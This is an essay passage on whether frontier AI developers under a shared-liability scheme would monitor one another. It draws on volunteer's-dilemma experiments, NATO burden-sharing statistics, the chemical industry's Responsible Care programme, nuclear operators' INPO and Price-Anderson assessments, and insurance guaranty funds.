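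The dilemma is asymmetric when the players' costs or gains differ. The same reasoning then leads to the strange result that the player with the lower cost can be the less likely to act. Suppose two players would each gain 50 if somebody acted, and acting costs the strong player 25 and the weak player 35. The strong player is indifferent between acting and waiting, and so willing to leave the choice to chance, only if the weak player waits 50% of the time. The weak player is indifferent only if the strong player waits 70% of the time. The strong player therefore acts only 30% of the time, and the weak player 50%. If there is a second weak player, the strong one acts just 1% of the time and each weak one 29%.

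Healy and Pate's *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma* repeats an example of this from the sociologist Andreas Diekmann, in which three bystanders see someone drowning and only one of them can swim. In the mixed equilibrium, where players randomise, the non-swimmers are expected to attempt the rescue. The results of Healy and Pate's own experiment were more sensible, with people volunteering less when it cost them more.

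The same problem arises with the detection tool described earlier, which would cost $0.8 billion and save A $2.08 billion and B $0.87 billion. In the mixed equilibrium, B would build it 62% of the time and A only 8% of the time. There would be a 35% chance that neither built it.

But the game has other equilibria, in which one player always acts and the others always wait. Diekmann conjectured that people would be more likely to settle on the equilibrium where the low-cost player acts if that equilibrium is risk dominant, which roughly means it is the safer choice for players unsure what the others will do. *Cooperation in an asymmetric Volunteer's dilemma game* (Diekmann, 1993) presents his analysis and an experiment.

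Later experiments mostly support the idea that the strong player acts. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2013), in *Individual heterogeneity and costly punishment*, found that when punishing cost some players less than others, groups tacitly left it to the strongest member, and so punished wrongdoers more effectively and wasted less effort.

Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, then tested whether this would happen even if the punisher lost money. They put 216 students in groups of four. In each round, one member could steal 50 units from each of the other three. If any victim paid to reclaim the money, all three got it back. In the first 15 rounds, a caught thief only had to return the money, and in the last 15 the thief also lost 60 units.

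In half of the groups, victims could profit by acting, and in the other half even the strongest victim would lose money. Diekmann and Przepiorka created the inequality by raising the other two victims' costs while keeping the strong victim's cost the same as in the equal groups.

| Cost to the three victims | Thefts punished by at least one victim | Thefts punished by exactly one victim | Members who stole when thieves faced a penalty |
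|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25 | 73% | 50% | 39% |
| 25, 35, 35 | 81% | 66% | 21% |
| 55, 55, 55 | 44% | 35% | 63% |
| 55, 65, 65 | 60% | 53% | 41% |

Making two of the victims weaker made the group better at punishing thieves. This result is some of the best experimental support for Olson's view that inequality can help a group get a shared good. Victims with equal costs of punishing had no obvious way to choose a volunteer, but when one had a lower cost, that player usually acted and the others usually waited.

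The strong victim also did most of the punishing when it cost 55 units to recover 50. A company might likewise punish a reckless rival at a loss. But a hundred units were worth one Swiss franc, so a student who acted at a loss gave up only about six American cents. That is very weak evidence about whether A would spend a billion dollars more than it expected to save.

Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, repeated the profitable version with either two or five victims. When costs were equal, an individual victim acted 47% of the time in the small groups and 24% in the large ones. A strong victim acted 88% of the time in the small groups and 73% in the large ones. In the last five rounds before the penalty began, that gap narrowed to 90% and 84%, apparently because students in the large groups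 had needed longer to learn the pattern. Przepiorka and Diekmann added this last comparison after seeing the results and treat it as preliminary.

Adding a fifth developer, E, to the shared-liability group could do more harm than this result might suggest. Each victim in the experiment lost 50 units however many victims there were, whereas adding E would shrink A's stake in D so much that A would no longer buy the inspection programme.

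Przepiorka and Diekmann also chose the strong player at random in each round, so a student who paid in one round could expect somebody else to pay later. A, however, would be the strong member every year. It might become less willing to pay as its total bill grew, or it might get used to the role. An experiment with permanent roles could distinguish between these possibilities.

Strong players in these experiments differed from the others only in their lower costs. Diekmann and Przepiorka noted in 2015 that nobody had tested whether a larger benefit would have the same effect. It should for a selfish player, who cares only whether the benefit exceeds the cost. But people may see the two cases differently. For example, it seems natural to ask the person who can swim to rescue someone, while the person who would miss the victim most might reasonably expect help.

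The strong player does not always act, either. *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues, 2019) retested Diekmann's conjecture and found that players do not necessarily settle on the equilibrium where the low-cost player volunteers, even when it is risk dominant. For developers, naming the responsible firm in advance would be safer than hoping that everyone recognises the obvious volunteer.

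### Making the game resemble shared liability

A victim in the stealing game knew that a theft had happened and could reverse it with certainty, but developers would first have to pay to discover whether a rival was doing anything dangerous. So the experiments are better evidence about whether someone will punish known misconduct than about whether anyone will look for it.

A closer test would give four players 300, 100, 40 and 20 tokens, matching the assets of A, B, C and D in billions of dollars. Each player would secretly choose a safe or a risky project. A risky project could cause a loss of 350 tokens, and the other players would have to pay whatever the responsible player could not. Before any loss occurred, players could pay to inspect another player's project and stop it if it was risky.

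If the models are right, the player with 300 tokens would pay for most of the inspections of the poorest player, and hardly anyone would inspect the richest. The results on fair shares suggest that the two middle players would also contribute a little. Even small payments from them would be informative, because the model predicts that they would contribute nothing to inspecting D.

The losses would need to be rare. If D's project had a 2% chance of failing in each round, as in the earlier example, about 55% of groups would finish thirty rounds without D causing a loss. A player who had paid for twenty inspections and seen nothing go wrong might conclude they were a waste of money. The students in the stealing game saw the result of every decision straight away, so they had no chance to make this mistake. A researcher could raise the risk to get more data from each session, but the experiment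 would then lack a main feature of the real problem.

Players would also need to be able to go bankrupt. Reuben and Riedl, for example, didn't allow punishments to push anyone's earnings for a period below zero. In the closer test, a failure by the poorest player would leave the second richest with about 13 tokens and the third with about 5. Researchers could then see whether these two became more reckless in the following rounds, as the domino effect predicts.

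Finally, the players would need to be rivals. A strong victim who profitably reclaimed the stolen money ended up 25 units behind the other victims, who had paid nothing. Most strong victims did it anyway, but they had nothing to gain from being ahead. A researcher could offer a large bonus to whoever had the most tokens at the end, and compare groups with and without the bonus. With the balances above, the richest player might be so far ahead that paying for inspections wouldn't put the bonus at risk, so the gap between the top two would have to be small. If the richest player stopped paying for inspections when doing so could lose them the bonus, competition between developers would be a serious threat to Friedman's proposal, even if one developer had enough at stake to pay for the monitoring alone.

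## Statistical tests on alliances and trade associations

The laboratory players were mostly students with small sums at stake. To test Olson's hypothesis on large organisations with real budgets, economists have mostly looked at NATO, the military alliance of the United States, Canada and most of Europe. Defence against a common enemy is a shared good because an army that deters an attack on the alliance protects every member, whoever paid for it. NATO's members are also extremely unequal, and their governments publish what they spend.

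### The first tests, in the 1960s

If large members carry more than their share, countries with bigger economies should spend a higher percentage of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 allies on both measures for 1964. The United States came first on both, spending 9.0% of its national product on defence, and Luxembourg came last on both, spending 1.7%. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.49. A different set of figures for 1960 gave 0.635. Both results are statistically significant at the 5% level, and the 1964 result held when Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for differences in income per person.

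With so few countries, a single one can change the correlation substantially. Leaving out the United States lowers the 1964 correlation to 0.36, which is not significant. Leaving out Portugal instead raises it to 0.73. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7% of it on defence, and some of its forces were suppressing an independence movement in Angola, which did nothing for the other allies. The 1964 figures therefore support the claim that the largest member paid disproportionately, but are much weaker evidence that, among the rest, bigger members paid more than smaller ones.

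Each ally paid for its own forces, but the allies split the cost of NATO's depots and pipelines by the negotiated percentages described earlier. The table, calculated from Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960, compares the two methods.

| Ally | Share of the group's national income | Share of military budgets | Share of common infrastructure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 74% | 37% |
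| United Kingdom | 9% | 8% | 10% |
| West Germany | 8% | 4% | 14% |
| France | 7% | 6% | 12% |
| The other ten | 14% | 8% | 28% |

For infrastructure, allies with higher national incomes tended to pay a smaller percentage of them, the reverse of the usual pattern. The correlation between national income and the percentage paid was −0.538. This is encouraging for dividing monitoring costs by assessment weight, because it shows that very unequal members can agree on percentages and that the largest need not pay most of the bill. But the depots were in continental Europe and became the property of the countries where they stood, so the smaller allies received an extra benefit for their money. The sums were also small compared with the cost of armies, and the allies might have bargained much harder over a bigger bill.

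The United Nations is a closer parallel to a system of assessments, because a committee of experts sets each country's contribution by formula. Olson and Zeckhauser compared what 97 members paid in 1961 with what they owed under the formula. Countries with larger economies tended to pay a larger share of their assessment, or even to exceed it (correlation 0.404). Smaller countries fell short more often, even though they risked losing prestige and membership rights. Courts would enforce a shared-liability statute, but if developers formed a voluntary mutual, A might end up covering what C and D chose not to pay, as well as what they couldn't.

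### Why the pattern faded

The correlation between size and defence spending did not last. Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-Riding in Alliances*, report that Sandler and Forbes (1980) found it fell from 0.319 in 1960 to 0.099 in 1975, and was not statistically significant after 1967. Sandler and Forbes's figure for 1960 is half the one that Olson and Zeckhauser gave for the same year, so the level depends on the data and method, but the decline is harder to dismiss because it appears within a single series.

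Sandler and Forbes attributed the decline to NATO's 1967 move from mutually assured destruction to "flexible response", which gave conventional forces a larger role. Nuclear deterrence can protect every ally at once, but a country's air defences mainly protect that country, so even a small ally that wants them has to buy its own. Plümper and Neumayer are not fully convinced. They argue that a country with good defences has less to fear from war and may be more willing to fight for its allies, so even protective weapons can benefit the whole group.

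Oneal and Diehl (1994), whose results Plümper and Neumayer also summarise, studied the years from 1950 to 1986 and allowed for other influences on spending, such as recent military disputes. They found that after 1967 economic size had about a quarter of its earlier effect on the share of output spent on defence, though the effect was still statistically significant.

### Growth in spending

Plümper and Neumayer think comparisons of this kind are fundamentally flawed because a high American percentage doesn't show that Denmark was free-riding. The United States stationed troops in 150 countries and had most of the world's aircraft carriers, so it would have spent a larger share of its income on defence than Denmark did even if NATO had never existed.

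A researcher could easily make the same mistake with AI developers. If A spent a larger share of its revenue on safety than C did, that might be because A had more dangerous models of its own to test. To test Olson's hypothesis, the researcher would have to separate what each firm spends on its own safety from what it spends on making other members safer. Company accounts don't usually list the two separately, so a statute might need to require it.

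Plümper and Neumayer therefore looked at how fast military budgets grew. For each of 12 allies of the United States, they used data from 1956 to 1988 to estimate how much the ally's spending growth changed when American growth rose by one percentage point. They also estimated how much it changed when Soviet growth rose by one point, counting only years in which Soviet spending grew faster than American spending. If the two estimates add up to at least 1, the ally was keeping pace and does not count as a free-rider. Norway's estimates were 0.02 and 0.48, which total about 0.5, so it counts as a free-rider.

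By this standard nearly every ally was a free-rider. Portugal was the one clear exception, and the result for West Germany varied with how it was analyzed. But the degree of free-riding was almost unrelated to the size of an ally's economy. Britain, which had 14 times Norway's national product in 1964, scored −0.36, well below Norway. Location mattered more. Excluding Portugal as an outlier, Plümper and Neumayer found a correlation of −0.72 between free-riding and closeness to a member of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. An ally counted as close if it shared a land border with a Pact country or lay within 150 miles of one by sea.

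This method has weaknesses too. An ally that starts with a tiny army and then keeps pace will not be classed as a free-rider, as Plümper and Neumayer acknowledge. Eleven or twelve countries are also too few to show what distinguishes the worst free-riders from the rest. In 1990 Palmer found that the larger of these allies did respond more strongly to American spending than the smaller ones. Plümper and Neumayer object that he compared levels of spending instead of growth, and ignored responses to Soviet spending.

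This result is weaker evidence against Olson's theory than it first appears. In the four-firm example, B and C both spend nothing on monitoring D, although B's stake is about two and a half times C's. When one member is far larger than any other, the simplest version of the theory predicts a gap between that member and the others, but no particular order among the others. The NATO data roughly fit this prediction.

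The finding about location also fits Olson and Zeckhauser's point that a country on the enemy's border may value defence more than one farther away. National income was therefore a poor measure of Norway's stake. Researchers could avoid this problem in a shared-liability group, because the assessment formula and the members' assets would give a reasonable estimate of what each firm stood to lose.

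### Alliances other than NATO

Evidence from a wider range of alliances is less favourable to the hypothesis. Josh Alley's 2021 study, summarised in PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances?*, covers 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and measures each member's size by its share of the alliance's combined GDP. He found little evidence that economically small members free-ride. Statecraft Lab, the research group where Alley worked, suggests in a 2021 note that this may be because alliance security is less of a public good than the theory assumes, or because members bargain over contributions.

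The first reason would matter less in a shared-liability group, because the law would make every solvent member gain when D became safer. The second could still apply. If developers bargain with each other as successfully as the allies Alley studied may have done, A would pay a smaller share of the total than the models predict.

*The likelihood of local allies free-riding* (Elias, 2017) gives more direct evidence about when small allies contribute. Elias examined 144 requests that the United States made to its local allies in the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. The allies free-rode 45% of the time, and the likelihood depended on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefit.

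A cannot stop C from gaining when D becomes safer, but it could refuse to share a detection tool with C until C helped pay for it. This threat is not very credible under shared liability, because C would be more dangerous without the tool, and A would pay most of the cost if C caused a catastrophe.

### NATO's spending in 2026

The NATO members that spend the largest share of their GDP on defence are now mainly countries near Russia. According to NATO estimates in *Defence Spending* (2026), a summary by the Estonian research institute ICDS, Lithuania will spend 5.33% of its GDP on core defence in 2026, Estonia 5.11%, Latvia 4.92% and Poland 4.68%. The American figure is about 3.2%, down from 3.71% in 2014, as The National (2026) reported. The European allies and Canada together will spend 2.53%.

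The United States still spends disproportionately on defence. In 2025 it had 52% of the allies' GDP but accounted for 60% of their defence spending, according to coverage of NATO's annual report in the trade publication Airforce Technology. The imbalance has shrunk since 1960, when the United States spent about 1.7 times as large a percentage of its income on defence as the other allies did on average. By 2026 the ratio was about 1.3.

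The Baltic states are three of the alliance's smallest economies but now have the heaviest burdens, perhaps because they are exposed to danger. They may feel insecure enough to come close to Olson and Zeckhauser's wartime exception, as developers B and C might.

However, the steepest increases near Russia followed its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when the danger was obvious. Developers would have to pay for monitoring before anything comparable had happened to them.

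The recent increases also reflect pressure from the United States, so they don't show what each ally would have chosen to spend without it. In 2025 the allies agreed to spend 5% of GDP on defence by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core defence and up to 1.5% for related purposes such as protecting infrastructure. The European allies and Canada raised their combined spending by almost 20% in real terms in 2025. But Spain still opposes the new target, and Czechia, Slovenia and Albania fell short in 2025 of the 2% target set in 2014. Developers could likewise fall short of their commitments under a safety agreement if the only penalty were criticism from other members.

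The allies will probably keep arguing about fairness whatever they spend. Hartley and Sandler (1999), in *NATO Burden-Sharing*, noted that different indicators produce different rankings, and that countries choose those that make their own burden look unfairly high. The United States can cite its $850 billion in defense spending, while Lithuania can cite the 5.33% of GDP it spends. A developer with a lot of compute and little revenue would likewise want the group to divide costs by revenue.

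### Differences between allies and competitors

Allies arm against an outsider, whereas members of a shared-liability group have to protect themselves from each other. The United States can make Norway safer without inspecting Norwegian bases, but A's inspections can make D safer only if D opens its laboratories. The NATO studies are therefore useful evidence about who pays, but they don't show whether the member under inspection would cooperate.

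The absence of an outside enemy could also make members less generous. In *Brothers in Arms* (2010), a laboratory experiment on alliances, players fighting an outside opponent free-rode far less than standard theory predicts. Once the opponent was gone, this solidarity could quickly weaken or disappear. Developers might see hostile legislators or an angry public as a common opponent, but they would still be competing with each other for customers.

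NATO's members also have good reasons to keep each other in the alliance, whereas A might be willing to pay for inspections of D but prefer that D close. This is a reason to expect less monitoring than one would predict from NATO's record, or monitoring designed to slow D down.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Chemical companies are more like AI developers in that they compete and the danger comes from their own plants. In December 1984, toxic gas from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The factory belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, but the disaster also hurt the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. The American industry's trade association later adopted Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes of practice on health, safety and the environment. Nuclear operators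 had already turned to self-regulation after an accident of their own.

A shared reputation works somewhat like shared liability, since each company loses something when another has an accident, though no formula determines how much. A large company with a famous name probably has more to lose than an obscure supplier of the same chemicals, so under Olson's hypothesis the large, well-known firms should do most of the work. Companies outside the association would gain from the industry's better reputation without doing anything. A statute would prevent this kind of free-riding by making every frontier developer a member.

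Companies also join voluntary associations for different reasons. A clean company may join because following the codes costs it little, and a dirty one because it needs the good publicity. If the association rarely punishes members who ignore the codes, the dirty company has the most to gain from joining. The programme could then fill up with the companies that most need to improve and least intend to.

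This makes it hard to judge such a programme by comparing members with outsiders. Suppose that, over ten years, members cut their pollution from 100 tonnes per plant to 80, while outsiders cut theirs from 50 to 40. Members still pollute twice as much per plant, but this could be because dirty firms joined. As with NATO, a snapshot can be very misleading about what membership achieves. Both groups improved by 20%, so the programme doesn't seem to have made members improve faster. But if members had been improving at only half the outsiders' rate before they joined, the programme may have helped them catch up to that rate.

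A trade association can threaten to expel a member that breaks its rules, but expulsion would make little sense in a shared-liability group. If the others expelled D, they would no longer have to pay for its catastrophes, so they would lose their reason to monitor it, and its victims would go uncompensated. D might welcome expulsion, since it would no longer owe anything for the failures of A, B or C. The group would need penalties that keep D in it, such as a higher assessment weight or a report to a regulator with the power to stop a dangerous project.

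## The record of American nuclear operators

Responsible Care gave chemical companies a reason to worry about each other's accidents but did not make them share the costs. American nuclear operators have shared both a reputation and liability for accident costs since the late 1970s, so their record is the closest thing to a test of Friedman's proposal.

### What operators owe for each other's accidents

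The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what nuclear operators can owe the public after an accident and requires them to have enough cover to pay that amount. An owner first buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. Under a 1975 amendment, every owner of a large reactor must also help pay for any accident that costs more than this, wherever it happens. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, puts the current maximum contribution at about $158 million per reactor in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. With 95 reactors taking part, these contributions could raise about $15 billion.

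If that isn't enough, owners can owe a 5% surcharge, which brings the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the annual maximum at $24.7 million per reactor, so collecting a full assessment would take nearly seven years. Constellation Energy has the largest American fleet, with 21 of the 95 reactors. The assessment on those 21 would be about $3.3 billion, or 22% of the total, although co-owners would pay part of it at some plants.

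The charge is a crude measure of activity and does not reflect safety. Hanson (2021), in *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*, approved a draft of the NRC's report to Congress that explains the formula. An owner's share is the maximum assessment on its own reactors divided by the maximum on all owners' reactors, so it depends only on how many reactors each owner has. An owner owes as much for a well-run reactor as for a badly run one. San Onofre Unit 1 in California no longer operates, but it counts as one of the 95 reactors and carries the same charge as the others. The formula adjusts for size only by allowing a group of small reactors at a single site to count as one.

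An owner that causes an accident also pays no more per reactor than any other owner. Under Friedman's exhaustion threshold, the responsible firm would have to spend everything it had before its peers paid anything. Under Price-Anderson, the owner of a single reactor that did $15.5 billion of damage would pay $158 million, about 1% of the total. If liability were its only concern, it would spend another dollar on precautions only if that dollar prevented at least about $98 of expected harm. In practice, the owner would also lose a very expensive reactor, which gives it a much stronger reason to be careful.

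But this rule removes one of the main weaknesses of the four-firm example, in which the other members had little reason to watch the richest. Suppose A, B, C and D divided every loss by assessment weight, whoever caused it. If A caused a $350 billion catastrophe, B would owe $87.5 billion instead of $31 billion, and the combined stake of B, C and D in A's conduct would rise from $50 billion to $140 billion. A's stake would fall from $300 billion to $210 billion. Legislators would therefore have to choose between making A more careful and making its peers more watchful. The exhaustion threshold looks better if they trust A's understanding of its own systems, but there is a case for the nuclear rule if they expect A to overlook dangers that an outsider might notice.

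Both rules leave the largest accidents uncovered. The draft that Hanson approved estimates that the 2011 Fukushima accident caused more than $200 billion in damage, about twelve times what the American system could pay. Congress has promised to consider further relief if an accident exceeds the limit, but the operators would owe nothing more.

### Why monitoring began only after Three Mile Island

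In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had the worst accident in the history of American nuclear power. Trout points out that operators already shared liability before the accident but had not created a mutual insurer or an effective system for policing each other. He takes this as a sign that shared liability may not be enough to make AI developers police each other.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The standard policy for the shared layer, printed in eCFR's *§ 140.109 Appendix I*, took effect on 1 August 1977, so operators had spent less than twenty months under it. They also had little at stake, since an owner could then owe at most $5 million per reactor.

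A rough calculation shows that the threat of assessments justified little spending on monitoring. The NRC draft gives a 5% chance of an accident that damages a reactor's core over ten years, or about 0.5% a year if it applies to the whole American fleet. Suppose the risk was the same in 1979 and any such accident would have brought the maximum assessment. Owners would have expected to pay $25,000 a year for each reactor, or less than $2 million across the industry's fewer than 80 large reactors. Even if the true risk was ten times higher, a perfect inspection system would have saved the whole industry less than $20 million a year in assessments. Olson's theory would not have predicted that any operator would pay for a national inspectorate to save that amount.

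The operators' response to the accident is more informative. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). Monitoring increased a great deal even though Congress left the maximum assessment at $5 million per reactor until August 1988.

Three Mile Island didn't lead to any assessments either. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the plant's private cover, which NRC documents put at either $140 million or $160 million. Reddy argues that INPO emerged partly because operators realised that someone else's negligence could trigger assessments against them. Some executives may have had this in mind, but Reddy offers no evidence, and the sums make it an unlikely main reason.

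Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the insurers paid in claims and legal costs. The accident also brought a political and regulatory backlash against operators that had nothing to do with it. If an idle reactor costs its owner $1 million a day, and an accident elsewhere led the NRC to close similar reactors for three months, each owner would lose $90 million per reactor, eighteen times the maximum assessment. According to Trout, operators concluded that they were "hostages of each other" and would have to police each other to protect their common reputation.

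This supports Friedman in one respect. Firms can organise serious monitoring when they believe another firm's accident would cost them a lot, and AI developers would face assessments of tens of billions of dollars. But the operators may have ignored the danger before 1979 because they thought an accident was nearly impossible, and a larger assessment might not have changed their minds. A's assessment for a catastrophe at D would be $208 billion, but if A's executives believed the yearly chance of one was one in a million, the expected cost would be only $208,000 a year. Three Mile Island changed operators' beliefs about the probability of an accident as well as its cost. AI developers would need to recognise that a catastrophe is a real possibility before one happens.

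A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to hide bad news. After the accident, the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both began to come out. According to Trout, the two companies abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners who wanted no more bad publicity. Assessments would create a similar temptation after a catastrophe, since evidence against D would increase what its peers owed. Before a catastrophe, however, the peers could reduce their expected bill only by making D actually safer.

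### How INPO gets operators to take part

INPO's members pay it dues and lend it experienced staff. INPO teams visit each plant, watch how people work, and rate the plant's performance. The inspectors' notes from one visit in 1985 list "peer evaluators", people on loan from other operators, alongside INPO's own employees. INPO also collects good practices and tells operators about mistakes made at other plants.

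The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations cannot fine anyone or close a plant, and relies mainly on peer pressure. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with other companies', and a poor rating embarrasses them in front of their peers. Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* describes how the industry's safety standards and management changed after Three Mile Island, and judges its self-regulation a surprising success.

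Insurance requirements make it very difficult for an operator to benefit from the industry's better reputation without paying for INPO. The NRC requires each site to have at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up after an accident. NEIL is currently the only company that provides this insurance. It insures only INPO members (Trout, 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). An operator that refused to join INPO would therefore lose the insurance it needs to operate.

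Olson called this a selective incentive, a private benefit that a group gives only to members who contribute to the shared good. Everyone gains from safer reactors, whether or not they pay, but only contributors can buy the insurance. INPO's founders therefore did not have to wait for the operator with the largest stake to pay for everything. INPO is also weak evidence for or against Olson's exploitation hypothesis, because members must pay regular dues to get insurance they need, and the amounts don't show what each would have volunteered.

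The insurance link also makes part of what operators pay depend on safety. Trout reports that INPO's inspections now influence NEIL's premiums, so a badly run plant can cost its owner more through the mutual, though not under Price-Anderson. Lawmakers drafting a shared-liability statute could copy this arrangement by setting assessments with a simple formula that is hard to dispute and leaving a mutual to charge for differences in care.

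### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom is a Pennsylvania plant that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran for itself and several co-owners. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the plant's decline in a confidential letter to the chairman of a committee of the company's board. Austin, an executive at Philadelphia Electric, forwarded the letter to the NRC with a note accepting that management was responsible (Austin 1988).

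INPO's inspectors found signs of declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the two most senior executives. They returned a year later, earlier than normal, and gave the plant their lowest rating. Pate told the chief executive that "standards of performance at the station are unacceptably low". He then sent a special letter about how defensive the company's managers were. He also met the chief executive privately about an error with the control rods, which govern the nuclear reaction. Similar errors had happened at other plants, but Peach Bottom's operators lacked the training to learn from them. In October 1986 INPO found some improvement and raised the plant's rating by one step.

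On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on the job. Workers later told the company's investigators about video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one described a time when everyone there was asleep.

INPO had therefore recognised that something was wrong 27 months before the shutdown, but its warnings had not fixed the problem, and it had not known how bad things were. The NRC found out from six General Electric engineers whom the company had assigned to the shifts to make the operators more professional. They went to the NRC after failing to get management to act. The engineers were there on every shift and had seen what visiting inspectors had not. But Pate thought that the operators resented the engineers and probably behaved worse because of them.

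A lack of money does not seem to have been Peach Bottom's main problem. The campaign group TMIA cites a 1987 Public Citizen report that repairs there cost $400 million between 1981 and 1985, more than at any other American nuclear plant. Pate blamed low standards and a lack of accountability at head office. If a laggard AI developer had the same problem, its peers could pay for more safety tests and still achieve very little.

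The other operators became much more involved after the shutdown. At the chief executive's request, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the plant's recovery. Two executives from other utilities later joined an INPO visit to Philadelphia Electric's head office. In August 1987 Pate told the committee of directors that the company's recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that any improvements were unlikely to last without fundamental changes at the top. This is the best evidence in the case that peers added something to government regulation, because Pate asked for more than he expected the regulator to require. The NRC turned out to be strict too, and rejected the company's claim that its problems were mainly confined to the plant.

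In December, Philadelphia Electric refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation, and changed its mind only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. His letter reviewing the affair complained that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at head office appeared to have been held accountable for the failure. He asked the company to send copies to the plant's co-owners, to NEIL and to the NRC's chairman, and supplied one for every director.

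Trout credits INPO with orchestrating the firing of a plant owner's two top executives by sharing its warnings with the board and the NRC. He takes the story from Rees and doesn't name the company, but it appears to be Philadelphia Electric. Trout's later article calls the disclosure a leak, but Pate was more open than that. He asked the company to pass on his criticisms itself. This worked because Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's permission to restart its reactors and could hardly ignore a damning report that the NRC had received.

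NEIL, the insurer, had asked for INPO's evaluations of Philadelphia Electric's plants as a condition of insurance, and the company had agreed in November 1984. NEIL should have known about the low rating more than a year before the shutdown. Yet none of the 31 events in Pate's chronology involves a higher premium or a threat to withdraw cover. NEIL may have acted privately, but the case gives no reason to think that an insurer would have stopped the dangerous behaviour before the NRC did.

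The size of the assessments also cannot explain why INPO pressed so hard. When Pate wrote his letter, the limit on what another operator could owe for an accident at Peach Bottom was still $5 million per reactor.

### Commonwealth Edison and today's largest fleet

The Peach Bottom case does not show that peers can discipline the biggest member of a group. Commonwealth Edison of Chicago was a harder test because in the 1990s it ran twelve reactors at six stations, more than any other American company. Three of the stations, Dresden, LaSalle and Zion, spent time on the NRC's list of plants that needed closer attention. In January 1997 the NRC demanded that the company explain why the agency should trust it to run all six stations. Zion closed permanently the following year.

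By then INPO had been inspecting plants for more than fifteen years. Under Price-Anderson, other operators had as much at stake in each of Commonwealth Edison's reactors as in anyone else's. Perhaps a company with twelve reactors was harder to embarrass, or INPO was reluctant to offend a member that supplied so much experience and staff. It may also be that six stations of different ages were difficult to run, and that the company's size gave it no protection from its peers.

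The public record cannot settle this because INPO keeps its ratings confidential. Outsiders know so much about its dealings with Peach Bottom only because Pate's letter ended up in the NRC's files. If INPO published how long each poorly rated plant took to improve, researchers could test whether plants in large fleets took longer. A shared-liability statute could require this disclosure from the start, perhaps with a delay before publication to protect commercial secrets.

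The reactors from both cases now belong largely to the same company. Philadelphia Electric's successor merged with Commonwealth Edison's parent in 2000 to form Exelon, which later separated its power stations into Constellation. A company with 21 reactors has its own reasons to spread a good practice from one plant to the rest, but a bad decision at head office can also affect all 21. If the largest operator became careless, INPO would have to challenge a company that accounts for more than a fifth of the industry's reactors. AI developers would face this problem from the start, because A has 60% of the group's total assessment weight.

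### Differences between utilities and AI developers

When operators founded INPO, most of them were regulated local monopolies. Philadelphia Electric would neither lose customers if Commonwealth Edison ran its plants well nor gain any if those plants closed, so the companies could lend each other engineers and discuss their mistakes quite freely. State regulators generally let utilities recover their reasonable costs from customers, so a chief executive who agreed to a new safety programme could expect customers to pay for much of it. An AI developer that lent its best researchers to inspect D would be helping a competitor, and would have to fund the work itself.

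Many reactors have since passed to companies that sell electricity in competitive markets. Their experience is a closer comparison, but these companies are not in the kind of race that AI developers are in, because no power company can take the whole market by starting its next reactor a few months early.

The operators also answered to a powerful regulator. In the Peach Bottom case, the NRC issued a critical report in June 1986, its chairman met privately with the company's chief executive that November, and its shutdown order forced the company to change. Nobody can say how much INPO's warnings would have achieved alone. Trout notes that the NRC's power to revoke licences remains important when peer pressure fails, and he cites the argument that INPO's system depends on a constant threat of stricter regulation. Friedman hopes that developers can act faster than regulators because they know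 more. INPO did know about Peach Bottom's problems early, but the reactors stopped only when the NRC ordered it.

Finally, nuclear inspectors had an easier job. Reactor designs were fairly stable, as Reddy points out, and physical limits restricted how they could fail. An inspector from one plant could usually recognise bad practice at another, and many of the failures at Peach Bottom would have been obvious to anyone who walked in at the right moment. In AI, a rival's engineers might spend weeks examining D's newest model and still not know whether it was dangerous.

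## The records of insurance guaranty funds, shipowners' clubs, clearing houses and oil companies

American nuclear operators all run the same kind of business, so they can split the cost of an accident by number of reactors. Groups of insurers, shipowners, derivatives traders and oil companies have had to share costs among members that differ in both activity and size. Their formulas are harder to agree on, and large members have sometimes changed them.

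### Guaranty associations and the failure of Penn Treaty

The state guaranty associations on which Friedman modelled his proposal pay a failed insurer's policyholders up to a limit and recover the money from insurers still in business. States can base their rules on the *Life and Health Insurance Guaranty Association Model Act* (2018) from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), an organisation of state regulators. Under this model law, an association divides most bills in proportion to the premiums each member received in the state during the three years before the failure. An insurer therefore can't lower its bill by shrinking after a competitor has failed.

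For each type of business, an insurer pays at most 2% of its average annual premiums in any one year, and the association collects the rest later. If a payment would endanger a member, the association can postpone it and charge the others more. A member must pay its bill before contesting it. An AI statute could copy several of these details. But the formula depends only on how much business an insurer does, so one that invests recklessly owes no more than a cautious one with the same premiums.

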